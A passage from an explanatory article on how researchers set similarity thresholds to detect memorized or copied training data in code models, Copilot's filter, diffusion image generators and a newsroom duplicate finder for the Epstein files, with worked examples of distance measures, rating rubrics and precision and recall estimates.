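A model can learn the rules of such exercises from many people's solutions. That would fit Meeus and colleagues' finding that the Python functions Olmo 3 32B matched only in behaviour had on average 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it matched in neither text nor behaviour. As with the sibling maths exercises, the model may not have stored the particular function it matched, and the match may not leak anything secret.

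The tested model may also write better code than the reference, since the later stage of training included much more than the tested functions. Meeus and colleagues concede this, but reply that the prompt didn't describe what the function should do, so better programming alone shouldn't let the model reproduce a company's rules. They also argue that reproducing such rules matters even if the comparison is imperfect.

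The first reply is convincing for the Bulgarian commission rates, but less so for the hash puzzle, where the reference model also looked for five zeros and so seems to have already learned at least part of the puzzle. It failed because it called an outdated library function, added an unnecessary check and returned the wrong kind of result. The later model's success on this function could easily come from better programming.

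The results for C raise a similar doubt. Olmo 3 32B matched the behaviour of about 8.1% of the C functions and its reference matched 6.3%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Yet 3.4% of the functions counted as memorized in behaviour only. The reference must therefore have matched some functions that the later model did not, amounting to at least 1.6% of the total. Some functions evidently change status between two versions of a model for reasons other than new memorization, so reporting the changes in both directions would help.

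These objections don't account for the clearest examples, but they make the 3.4% hard to interpret as a rate of leaked secrets. A stronger test would compare the functions used in training with similar ones that the developer had randomly left out.

### How Copilot draws the line

GitHub's filter for Copilot compares text without running any code, because it has to work while somebody is typing. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the original rule, introduced in June 2022, as a minimum match of 150 characters, ignoring spaces. The rule now counts lexemes, the smallest meaningful pieces of code, such as a name, a number or a bracket. *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, by GitHub vice president Salva, gives the minimum as 65 matching lexemes, or about 150 characters.

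The library fine function has only 27 lexemes, so even an exact copy would be too short unless the code around it also matched. Copilot does check the surrounding code, using about 150 characters that include both the suggestion and its context. GitHub promises to hide "a near match" in most Copilot products, but doesn't define how near it has to be.

If users choose to see matching suggestions instead of blocking them, Copilot lists the matching public files and any licence it finds. GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The search covers all public code on GitHub, whether or not the model trained on it, and leaves out code from anywhere else, so this figure isn't a memorization rate. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the user has edited.

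The blocking option doesn't cover every product. Copilot's coding agent, which works on longer tasks by itself, marks matches in its logs but doesn't block them, even for users who have chosen blocking (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026).

Salva explains that GitHub will defend business customers against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions if they have set the filter to block matches. The 65-lexeme rule therefore has an agreed practical meaning in GitHub's contracts with these customers, although a court could still find that a shorter passage infringes copyright.

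When GitHub first studied the problem, in an internal trial, its automatic filter found 473 suggestions that overlapped significantly with the training code. A researcher then sorted these into groups by hand. GitHub (2021) published the cases because other people might group them differently.

### When similarity suggests copying

In US copyright law, a plaintiff can prove copying without proving that the defendant had access to the work if the similarity is so "striking" that independent creation is implausible. This matters for models whose developers keep their training data secret. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to turn that idea into a rule for code.

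Researchers tested WizardCoder, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 Python functions it had trained on and 10,000 it had probably never seen. The model received each function's description and everything else except the body, which it had to write. The researchers compared its code with the original by BLEU, edit similarity and Jaccard similarity, and took the highest of the three scores. The unseen functions generally scored lower, but a few reached 1, so even a perfect score for text similarity doesn't prove copying.

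Xu and colleagues therefore required all four of these conditions:

- The original function's body has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points plus one, is above 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

The text threshold is lower than the 0.75 that Meeus and colleagues used, but the other conditions make the rule much stricter. The library fine function cannot qualify because it is too short and its complexity is only 3. In the experiment, 24 functions from the model's training data satisfied the rule, and no unseen functions did. In a second test with new functions and an additional model, 33 outputs satisfied it, all for functions from the training data.

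Five developers and three lawyers then compared those 33 outputs with the originals. On average, a reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of the 33 cases. The reviewers did not know where the code came from, but they saw only pairs that had already met the standard. Including similar pairs that had failed it would have better tested whether people use the same threshold.

The choice of unseen functions also partly explains the lack of false alarms. Xu and colleagues removed any function that their search matched to training code at a Jaccard similarity of 0.2. This was a sensible way to make sure the model hadn't seen the remaining functions, but it probably also removed many ordinary functions that different programmers write in nearly the same way, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

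Xu and colleagues accept that their rule may miss many copies, since they designed it to avoid false accusations. It would miss a model that reproduces a long function but leaves out the comments. Across 14 models from 2024 or earlier, between 0% and 2.17% of outputs met the rule on a set of 4,187 widely reused functions. Those figures are best read as rates of the most obvious copying.

*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compares ChatGPT's code with code under copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. It gives results for similarity thresholds from 0.7 upwards in steps of 0.05, rather than choosing a single one. Its authors judged the vast majority of cases above 0.7 to be suspicious, along with a few below it.

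## Comparing images

Exact matching misses many copied texts and functions, and it finds almost no copied images. Even when a generated picture looks identical to a training picture, nearly all of its pixels differ slightly in colour. Researchers who study image generators therefore need a similarity measure and a threshold from the start.

### Pixel distance

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. To compare two images *a* and *b*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the difference between each pair of matching numbers, squared it, averaged the squares and took the square root:

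$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of colour values, which is 786,432 for a 512 by 512 pixel image. Identical images have a distance of 0. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG moves it about 0.02 from the original on average. Nasr and colleagues counted an output as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image.

A few simple edits show how this threshold behaves:

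| Change to the image | Distance from the original | Copy at 0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| Every value is 0.16 brighter | 0.16 | No |
| 2% of the values go from black to white | 0.14 | Yes |
| Stripes one pixel wide move sideways by one pixel | 1.00 | No |

The brightened image doesn't count as a copy, although it is plainly the same picture. The image with 2% of its values changed does count, although that 2% could cover a number plate or a face in a crowd. The stripes are an extreme case, but cropping, shifting or mirroring an ordinary photo can also produce a large distance, because the formula only compares pixels in the same position.

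### Looking for copies in Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues tested version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It is a diffusion model, which means that its developers added random noise to training images and trained a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, so a picture that keeps coming back may be a memorized one. The search used this idea:

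1. Find the most repeated images among the 160 million in the training data. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would take too long, so Nasr and colleagues compared embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. These have only 512 numbers per image.
2. Use the captions of the 350,000 most repeated images as prompts, and generate 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total.
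3. Look for prompts where at least 10 of the 500 pictures are nearly identical to one another.
4. Compare those pictures with the training image that the caption came from.

In step 3, the pixel distance wrongly matched many pictures that shared only a grey background. Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each picture into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between corresponding tiles, and used the largest. Suppose two product photos have identical backgrounds in 15 tiles but different products in the last, where the distance is 0.4. The distance for the whole picture is √(0.4²/16) = 0.1, which looks like a match, while the largest tile distance is 0.4 and does not.

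The search found 94 training images that the model had reproduced within a distance of 0.15. Nasr and colleagues also checked the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by eye and found 13 near copies that the threshold had missed. They report a total of 109, but 94 and 13 make 107. The threshold caught 86% or 88% of the copies that people recognised, depending on which total is used. That is a good result, but it only covers pictures the search had already ranked highly.

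The search can also miss copies. If a prompt produces a memorized image in 1% of its outputs, 500 pictures will include about 5 copies, which is usually too few for step 3. Outputs can also repeat without being copies of a training image. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, repeatedly added noise to generated pictures and had the model remove it. Some pictures settled into a stable image, such as stripes or a nearly uniform colour, that matched no single training image. This happened to about half the pictures from one model at an early stage of training. Comparing outputs with one another is therefore a good way to find candidates, but somebody still has to compare the candidates with the training data.

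Nasr and colleagues deliberately used a narrow definition of copying. When they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced an easily recognisable one, but the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away, so it didn't count as a copy. They point out that such a picture could still harm somebody's privacy. Of the images they extracted, 58% were photos with a recognisable person as the main subject.

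They then applied the method to Imagen, a larger Google model, and extracted 23 of the 1,000 most repeated images. They call this rate significantly higher than Stable Diffusion's, which was 94 out of 350,000, or about 1 in 3,700. However, part of the gap comes from the choice of sample, because the 1,000 most repeated images in a training set are much easier to extract than the next 349,000. Their test of unusual images, meaning those whose CLIP embeddings lie far from all others, gives a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual training images, each of which occurred only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual ones.

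### Why a fixed distance fails for blue skies

Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photos, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each model saw a random half of the photos and generated about 65,000 images. These models take no text prompts, so the researchers could not use captions to guess which photo an output might have copied. They had to compare each of the million or so outputs with the entire collection.

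Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from the nearest photo, but it was about equally close to many other photos of skies. The real copy was another output, 0.07 from its nearest photo and more than 0.2 from almost everything else in the collection. Any fixed threshold high enough to include the copy would also include the sky.

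Nasr and colleagues tried other measures as well, including CLIP embeddings and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of the image. None of them reliably identified copies in CIFAR-10. What worked was to compare the distance to one training image *x* with the average distance to the 50 nearest ones:

$$\text{relative distance}=\frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{0.5\times\frac{1}{50}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat{x},y)}$$

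Here *x̂* is the output and *S* contains the 50 training images closest to it. If the 50 images closest to the generated sky are 0.07 away on average, its relative distance is 0.06/0.035, or about 1.7. If the average for the other output, the real copy, is 0.2, its relative distance is 0.07/0.1 = 0.7, which is now lower than the sky's.

With this measure, the search found copies of 1,280 different photos, about 2.5% of the collection. Nasr and colleagues report that the result did not depend much on the factor of 0.5 or the choice of 50 neighbours.

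### The one-third rule

Several later papers use a simpler version of the same idea. An output counts as a copy if its nearest training image is less than one third as far away as the second nearest:

$$\frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},\text{nearest})}{\ell_2(\hat{x},\text{second nearest})}<\frac{1}{3}$$

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, credit the rule to a workshop paper by Yoon and others from the same year. They describe the one third as an empirical threshold that fits what people perceive as memorization. Some invented distances show how it works:

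| Output | Nearest | Second nearest | Ratio | Copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blue sky | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.92 | No |
| Copy of a car photo | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | Yes |
| The same copy, when the training data also contains a near-duplicate of that photo | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 | No |

The generated car is identical in the last two rows, but a near-duplicate in the training data stops the rule from flagging it. This is a serious weakness, because models are especially likely to memorize images that occur many times. Near-duplicates have less effect on the average over 50 neighbours. If the car photo has one near-duplicate and the other 48 neighbours are 0.2 away, the average barely changes, and it takes dozens of near-duplicates to stop the copy from being flagged.

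A short derivation shows how close an output has to be. Write *d*₁ for its distance from the nearest training image, *d*₂ for its distance from the second nearest, and *D* for the distance between those two training images. The direct route is never longer than a detour, so *d*₂ is at most *d*₁ + *D*. The rule requires *d*₂ > 3*d*₁, and therefore

$$D\;\ge\; d_2-d_1\;>\;2d_1$$

To count as a copy, an output must be less than half as far from its nearest training image as the two training images are from each other. If two photos of skies are 0.06 apart, the output must come within 0.03 of one of them, which removes most of the false alarms. But if two versions of the same photo are 0.01 apart, the output must come within 0.005, and even saving a picture as a JPEG usually changes it more than that.

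The rule gets stricter as a collection grows, because more photos leave smaller gaps between them. In one of Gu and colleagues' main results, 92% of outputs were copies when models were trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos, 9% with 5,000 and none with all 50,000. Some of this drop could come from the stricter rule rather than the models.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the fall is real. They gave every photo its own label and trained a model to generate an image for each label. More than 65% of its outputs were copies, even with all 50,000 photos, so the rule can still detect copies in the full collection. Gu and colleagues also repeated their comparisons using the average distance to the nearest training image, which needs no threshold, and reached the same conclusions.

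Still, the 0% figure contrasts with the 1,280 photos that Nasr and colleagues extracted from models trained on the same collection. Gu and colleagues generated only 10,000 images, but that many from the earlier models would have contained at least 12 copies on average. The models also differed, and each of the earlier ones was trained on only half as many photos. Nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the rule without scoring the same outputs under both rules.

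### A looser ratio, and three cars

Verma and colleagues still use one third in their 2026 paper, but *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) raises the ratio to two thirds. This looser test requires only *d*₂ > 1.5*d*₁, so by the same derivation *D* only has to be more than half of *d*₁. An output can therefore count as a copy even when it is further from its nearest training image than the two training images are from each other.

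Zhou and colleagues tested the looser rule on models trained on 1,000 photos of pet cats and 200 of caracals, a kind of wild cat. The rule flagged 128 of 1,000 images from a standard diffusion model and as few as 4 of 1,000 from their own modified models, which learn to blend neighbouring training images. This is good evidence that the modifications reduce copying. However, the paper describes the standard model's behaviour on this small collection as pure memorization, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 12.8%. Either the examples in the paper are not typical, or even the looser rule misses many copies.

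On CIFAR-10, the ratio was almost the same for all of Zhou and colleagues' models, although they could see that some copied less than others. They tried other measures, which also failed to separate the models, and then built a longer procedure. From 100,000 outputs per model, they selected those that were unusually close to one photo compared with the next 49 closest, checked them with an embedding, and had a person look at the remaining pairs. Replacing a measure that plainly doesn't work is reasonable, but researchers who keep changing the measure until it shows the expected difference can find that difference by chance, so it helps that Zhou and colleagues describe the failed attempts.

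Three photos of cars turned up again and again among the copies. At least two of them occur more than 50 times in CIFAR-10, so Zhou and colleagues counted the pairs with and without the three cars:

| Model | All copies | Without the three cars |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 514 | 324 |
| Without the noise level as an input | 447 | 264 |
| Also blends 10 neighbours | 530 | 238 |
| Also blends 30 neighbours | 426 | 172 |

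The model that blends 10 neighbours copied slightly more than the standard model in the full count, but about a quarter less without the cars, so three photos out of 50,000 reverse the comparison. Zhou and colleagues argue that blending can't help when the neighbours are all the same picture, and recommend removing duplicates before training. That makes sense, but removing near-duplicates also requires a threshold, which affects the measured memorization rate.

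### Embeddings that recognise edited copies

Pixel distance can be large between a picture and a brightened or shifted copy of it. Perceptual measures are designed to match human vision more closely. LPIPS, which Zhang and others introduced in 2018, feeds both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses, weighted to fit people's judgements of small distortions. DreamSim, from 2023, combines several embeddings, tuned to fit people's judgements of larger differences, such as layout, pose and content.

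These measures tolerate small changes better than pixel distance does, but two images can look very similar to most people without one being a copy of the other, such as photos of the Eiffel Tower by different photographers. LPIPS can still be useful in other parts of an experiment. Verma and colleagues use its features to check whether an image has stopped changing as they repeatedly add and remove noise, but they use the one-third rule to decide whether it is a copy.

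SSCD (Pizzi et al., 2022) is an image embedding designed to detect copies. The network trains on several edited versions of each image, for example with different crops or colours. It learns to give these versions similar embeddings and to give different images dissimilar ones, even if they show the same kind of thing. The SSCD score of two images is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so identical images score 1.

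In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared SSCD with nine other ways of finding copies. They built test images by pasting objects from one photo into another, or by keeping part of a photo and letting a diffusion model fill in the rest. They also used existing tests in which a method has to find photos of the same building or the same species of bird. The table gives some of the results. A score of 100 means the method ranked every correct match above all other images. They used DINO, a general-purpose image model, to compare images part by part.

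| What the method has to find | SSCD | CLIP | DINO, by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photo that an object or background came from | 67.0 | 20.4 | 46.4 |
| A photo that shares half of the image | 99.9 | 47.5 | 98.9 |
| A photo that shares one square patch | 96.1 | 8.8 | 95.9 |
| Other photos of the same Oxford building | 30.2 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| Other photos of the same species of bird | 2.0 | 8.6 | 5.8 |

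SSCD is far better than CLIP at finding reused material and worse at finding pictures of the same subject, as a copy detector should be. A high CLIP score is weak evidence of copying because CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and two pictures can fit the same caption without sharing any material.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Somepalli and colleagues count an output as copying if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image apart from small changes such as flips or crops. They admit that the level of similarity required is subjective, and say they would rather show the results than pick an arbitrary definition. They still needed a threshold to select examples, and chose an SSCD score of 0.5.

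Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 random images from a set of 12 million used in the last rounds of its training. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5 with at least one image in that set, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying among these outputs. In one case, the model reused a room and its furniture and changed only the painting on the wall.

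No output matched the image whose caption was its prompt. Comparing each output only with that image, as Nasr and colleagues did, would have found no copies. The captions worked more like triggers for copies of other images. For instance, about 20% of prompts ending in "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa.

The search covered 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true number of copies is probably higher. For example, the model could reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, which is in the training data but not among the images searched.

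In a follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used prompts that real people had written. Captions from the training data may encourage copying, and most users don't write prompts that way. The researchers generated 100,000 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared them with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the training set. About 1.2% of the generated images scored above 0.5.

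The 1.2% found by searching 40% of the data can't simply be scaled up to 3% for a full search, because a memorized image often occurs many times in the training data and finding any one copy is enough. If an image has 10 copies scattered at random, a search of 40% of the data has a 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, chance of including at least one. For an image that occurs once, the chance is 40%. The search therefore probably found most of the heavily repeated images and missed many of the others.

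Some of the 1,200 matches were also false positives. Outputs with a simple texture can score high against a training image with a similar texture, as blue skies do in CIFAR-10. As with text, searching more items makes coincidental matches more likely, so a threshold of 0.5 is looser in a search of 400 million images than in one of 12 million. This is one reason not to take the fall from 1.88% to 1.2% as evidence that the newer model copies less. The prompts also differed, which may partly offset the effect of search size.

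To check for such coincidences, Somepalli and colleagues (2022) also measured how similar each training image was to its nearest neighbour in the training data. When a model was trained on only 300 photos of faces, its outputs were much closer to the training photos than those photos were to one another, a clear sign of copying. When a model was trained on the whole collection of faces, the two sets of scores largely overlapped.

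They found a similar overlap for a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. No output scored above 0.65, and the highest-scoring ones were very similar to training images but not exact copies. The scores were highest for theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas. Photos of these tend to look alike, so a high score for a theatre curtain is weaker evidence of copying than the same score for a shopping cart.

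Across these two papers, the same research group used SSCD with four different thresholds:

| SSCD score above | What the researchers took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | An output closely reproduces an image that is repeated in the training data |
| 0.5 | An output probably copies at least part of a training image |
| 0.7 | Two training images are nearly identical |
| 0.95 | Two training images are duplicates |

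Some of these differences have a good reason. An output that reuses one sofa should count as a copy, but discarding every training photo with that sofa might remove useful data. It is harder to see why the threshold for near-identical training images should be 0.7 in one paper and 0.95 in the other. The choice also affects a reported result. At 0.95, the training images that outputs copied most closely had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image. Both numbers would be higher at 0.7, and the ratio between them could change.

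SSCD can also miss the one difference that matters, as the text search did with the two flight advertisements. For example, two bar charts with the same colours and layout but different data would probably get a high similarity score.

For most of their 2023 experiments, Somepalli and colleagues avoided a threshold and reported the 95th percentile, the score that the top 5% of outputs exceed. They considered an average uninformative because the many original outputs would dilute the few copies. But the percentile is also uninformative when copies are rare. In the test with real prompts, only 1.2% of outputs scored above 0.5, so the 95th percentile was at most 0.5. It would not have passed 0.5 even if the number of copies had tripled. The percentile works better for the small models they trained themselves, which copied more often.

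### Copies of part of an image

Somepalli and colleagues explain why a single distance between whole images can't handle a generated picture that copies a car from one training photo and a tree from another. We would want the picture to be very close to both photos. But if it is within 0.1 of each, the two photos can't be more than 0.2 apart, so the measure would have to treat them as similar even though they share nothing.

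They divide each embedding into pieces that correspond roughly to regions of the image, compare the pieces one by one, and keep the highest score. Suppose there are four equally important pieces. If one matches perfectly and the other three have a similarity of 0, the highest score for a single piece is 1, while the score for the whole image is 0.25, well below a threshold of 0.5.

Nasr and colleagues divided images into tiles and scored each pair by the tile that matched worst, so two pictures counted as the same only if every tile was close. Using the best match instead finds a copied car in a new scene, but it also flags any two pictures with the same patch of blank wall. To find partial copies, a researcher has to accept more false alarms or find a way to ignore uninformative regions.

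Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, studied "template verbatims", copies that are complete except for one region. Many came from online shops. A typical example is a photo of a furnished room that occurs in the training data with many carpet colours. The model reproduces the room, but the carpet may be a different colour.

To find these copies, Webster searched the training data for the images closest to each output and made a mask that covers the part that varies. The comparison then ignores everything under the mask:

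$$\min_{k,\,j}\;\big\|\,m\odot(y_k-\hat{x}_j)\,\big\|_2^2$$

Here *x̂*ⱼ is one of several outputs from the same prompt and *y*ₖ is one of its nearest training images. The mask *m* is 0 in the region that varies and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ denotes multiplication position by position.

Webster's threshold for ordinary copies was 0.12, which Webster describes as slightly more relaxed than the 0.15 used by Nasr and colleagues, although the number is smaller. The two numbers are on different scales because Webster's formula doesn't take the square root. If both formulas average over colour values from 0 to 1, Webster's 0.12 corresponds to about 0.35 on Nasr and colleagues' scale, which is much more relaxed than 0.15. Webster also removed false alarms by hand, so the counts don't depend on the threshold alone.

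The table gives the number of copies that Webster found in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The developers of version 2 had removed duplicates from its training data.

| Kind of copy | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, matches the image that the caption came from | 71 | 4 |
| Whole image, matches a different training image | 37 | 0 |
| Everything except one region | 45 | 21 |

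Comparing each output only with its caption's own image would have found 71 of the 153 copies for version 1 and 4 of the 25 for version 2. By that measure, removing duplicates cut copying by 94%, but the number of copies with one changed region fell by only 53%. According to Webster, a tool that compares whole images doesn't flag photos with different carpets as duplicates, so they stay in the training data and the model is trained on the rest of the room repeatedly. These figures are counts from a search for copies, not rates, but they closely resemble the results for text, where passages with a few changed words survived deduplication and still contributed to memorization.

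Using the mask also means choosing which differences to ignore. Several of the room photos had captions for Shaw Floors, a flooring brand, so the mask hid the carpet being sold. The carpet's colour may matter much more to the shop than to the photographer.

Webster also reports copies that this procedure misses. Some outputs were slightly cropped, rescaled or distorted versions of a training image, and the procedure missed them although the copying was obvious by eye. Others contained patches of training images in different positions. A mask doesn't help with those, because the formula still compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position.

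## Checking the measure against human judgement

A similarity score means little until someone has looked at pairs of items. Often the researcher who chose the measure reads a few dozen matches. A more careful check is to have people judge a planned sample of pairs by a written rule and compare their judgements with the scores. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that people consider copies, and recall is the share of all copies that the measure flags.

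### Writing the rule down

Raters need a rubric, a written rule for what counts as a copy. Easy pairs hardly need one, so a good rubric deals mostly with borderline cases and gives examples of them. Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, compared two methods on 1.6 billion web pages, one based on Broder's shingles and the other on the technique behind SimHash. One person then judged about 3,800 of the pairs that the methods had flagged, using these categories:

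- **Correct:** the pages differ only in something like a timestamp, a visitor count or the web address, or visitors can't see the difference. Entry pages to the same site also count.
- **Incorrect:** the main item differs, as when two shop pages have the same surrounding text but sell different products.
- **Undecided:** the difference is minor, the evaluator can't tell, or the pages are the same form filled in with different values that a visitor could erase.

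The precision was 0.38 for shingles and 0.50 for the other method. Henzinger points out that many applications would treat the filled-in forms as duplicates, which would raise the figures to 0.42 and 0.68. Changing this one line of the rubric would more than double the gap between the methods, with the same algorithms and thresholds.

### Choosing the pairs and briefing the raters

It is better to divide the range of scores into bands and draw pairs from each for people to judge, with extra pairs near the threshold. A random sample of all possible pairs would contain hardly any copies, and a sample of only the top matches would leave out the copies the measure missed.

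Raters shouldn't see the scores, since a pair marked 0.96 already looks like a copy. They also shouldn't know how the items were made. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) showed 152 people eight pairs of images and asked them to rate each pair's similarity from 1 to 7. Half the instructions said that the creator of the later image had copied the earlier one, and half said that the creator hadn't known about it. The same images received an average rating of 4.61 with the first version and 4.28 with the second.

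In another experiment, everyone knew that one photograph was a copy of the other. People who read that the original took ten minutes to set up rated the pair at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 7.21 for people who read that it took two months. The share who gave a 9 or 10 was 20.1% in the ten-minute group and 28.7% in the two-month group. Information about lost sales made no difference. The instructions in both experiments were to consider only the works themselves.

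These effects are modest, and in the experiment about copying they came largely from two pairs of rugs. But a researcher who counted ratings of 9 and above as copies would have reported a copying rate more than 40% higher because of one irrelevant sentence. Labels such as "training image" and "model output" could have a similar effect, so neutral labels are safer.

### Measuring agreement

If only one person rates each pair, nobody can tell whether the rubric works or the rater merely has firm opinions. Suppose two people each judge the same 100 pairs:

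| | Second rater: copy | Second rater: not a copy |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: copy | 15 | 5 |
| First rater: not a copy | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 85 pairs, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The first rater says "copy" 20% of the time and the second 25%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

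Correcting for chance agreement matters most when copies are rare. Two raters might judge 100 pairs and agree that one is a copy and 93 are not. If each rater also calls three pairs copies that the other rejects, they agree on 94% of pairs, but kappa is only 0.22.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, checked their measure against human judgement more thoroughly than most. They studied whether image generators reuse famous pictures when the prompt is only a title. To score reuse, they divided each generated image into 16 patches and calculated the share that closely matched some patch of the original. They then sampled 1,000 pairs with low, medium and high scores, and three people rated each pair after seeing examples. The raters said whether the new image evoked the same cultural reference and, if so, how much of the original it reused.

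On the yes-or-no question, agreement between raters was 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. An automatic test of the same question matched the majority vote 91% of the time. However, the published precision and recall imply that about 79% of the majority votes were "yes", so a test that always returned "yes" would have matched that often. Kappa between the automatic test and the majority vote works out at about 0.73, which is still good.

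The reuse score had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings overall. The correlation was 0.84 among pairs with high reuse and 0.68 among those with low reuse, but only 0.35 among those in between, where a researcher would usually put a threshold.

### Duplicate pages in the Epstein files

In January 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison while facing sex-trafficking charges. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the search engine that the New York Times built for its reporters. A language model turned a reporter's question into database queries and returned an answer with links to the documents. Because the release contained many repeated pages, some with new reference numbers and some scanned again at a different angle, the team also built a duplicate finder called Diff.

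Diff compares two pages by a text embedding and by a difference hash, 64 bits that record which parts of a shrunken image are brighter than their neighbours. When both pages have text and an image, the score is

$$s=\frac{s_{\text{text}}+s_{\text{vis}}+1}{3}$$

where *s*<sub>text</sub> and *s*<sub>vis</sub> are the cosine similarities of the embeddings and the hashes. The added 1 prevents undefined scores for blank pages, but it also raises everything else, so two pages with 0.70 on both parts score 0.80. The team used a threshold of 0.92, which requires the two parts to average at least 0.88.

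After the rush was over, Nguyen and colleagues matched each of 2,683,926 pages with its nearest neighbour and checked a sample of 400 pairs by hand. Their rubric follows the way reporters think about documents:

- **Exact duplicate:** the same page, even if it has a new reference number.
- **Near-duplicate:** the same page with different parts blacked out.
- **Distinct:** pages from different documents, even if they use the same form or have the same standard footer.
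- **Unsure:** a blank or fully redacted page. These pairs don't count towards the results.

Nguyen and colleagues count pages with different redactions as false positives for Diff, so apparently only exact duplicates count as correct. That makes sense for reporters, because a name redacted in the first version of a page may be visible in the second.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
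| 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.92 (used) | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

### Weighting by how common each score is

The precision of 0.28 isn't simply the share of correct pairs among those that the annotator checked. The sample included 60 pairs that scored at least 0.97 and 150 between 0.92 and 0.97, but the second group is far larger in the real collection:

| Score | Pages | Pairs checked | Estimated share of true duplicates |
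|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 or more | 82,417 | 60 | 64% |
| 0.92 to 0.97 | 547,899 | 150 | 22.5% |
| Below 0.92 | 2,053,610 | 190 | 1.4% |

Averaging the top two percentages would give a precision of 0.43. To get the right answer, each has to count in proportion to the number of pages it stands for:

$$\frac{82{,}417\times0.64+547{,}899\times0.225}{82{,}417+547{,}899}\approx\frac{176{,}000}{630{,}000}\approx0.28$$

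Recall has to be estimated the same way. Diff found about 176,000 duplicates and missed about 29,000 (1.4% of the pages below the threshold), so its recall is 176,000/205,000 = 0.86. The 1.4% probably comes from only about two duplicates in the sample. One more would have lowered recall to about 0.80, which helps explain why the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 1.00. This estimate covers only each page's nearest neighbour, so it leaves out any duplicates that Diff ranked lower.

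The unsure pairs, 18% of the total, add more doubt because precision ranges from 0.21 to 0.43 and recall from 0.59 to 0.83, depending on whether those pairs count as duplicates or as distinct. Nguyen and colleagues used one annotator because they considered the rubric explicit enough for anyone to reproduce the labels exactly, which may be true but would take a second annotator to confirm.

By these estimates, a pair that scores between 0.92 and 0.97 has a 22.5% chance of being a true duplicate. Under the earlier formula for weighing mistakes, flagging it makes sense only if a missed duplicate is at least 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. For reporters, a false alarm seems worse, because it can hide a new page, while a missed duplicate wastes a few minutes. About 454,000 of the flagged pages weren't exact duplicates, and the example query that Nguyen and colleagues published leaves out every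 flagged page.

They reply that reporters needed to separate new information from noise quickly, and that they adjusted the threshold in response to reporters' feedback. That feedback may have pushed the threshold too low, because reporters notice when a search returns the same page twice but can't tell when it leaves a page out.

### When a higher score isn't safer

Raising a threshold usually improves precision, as it did for Diff. Henzinger found the same for shingles, where precision rose steadily from 0.24 at the lowest score, 2, to 0.85 at the highest, 6. More than half of the flagged pairs scored 2.

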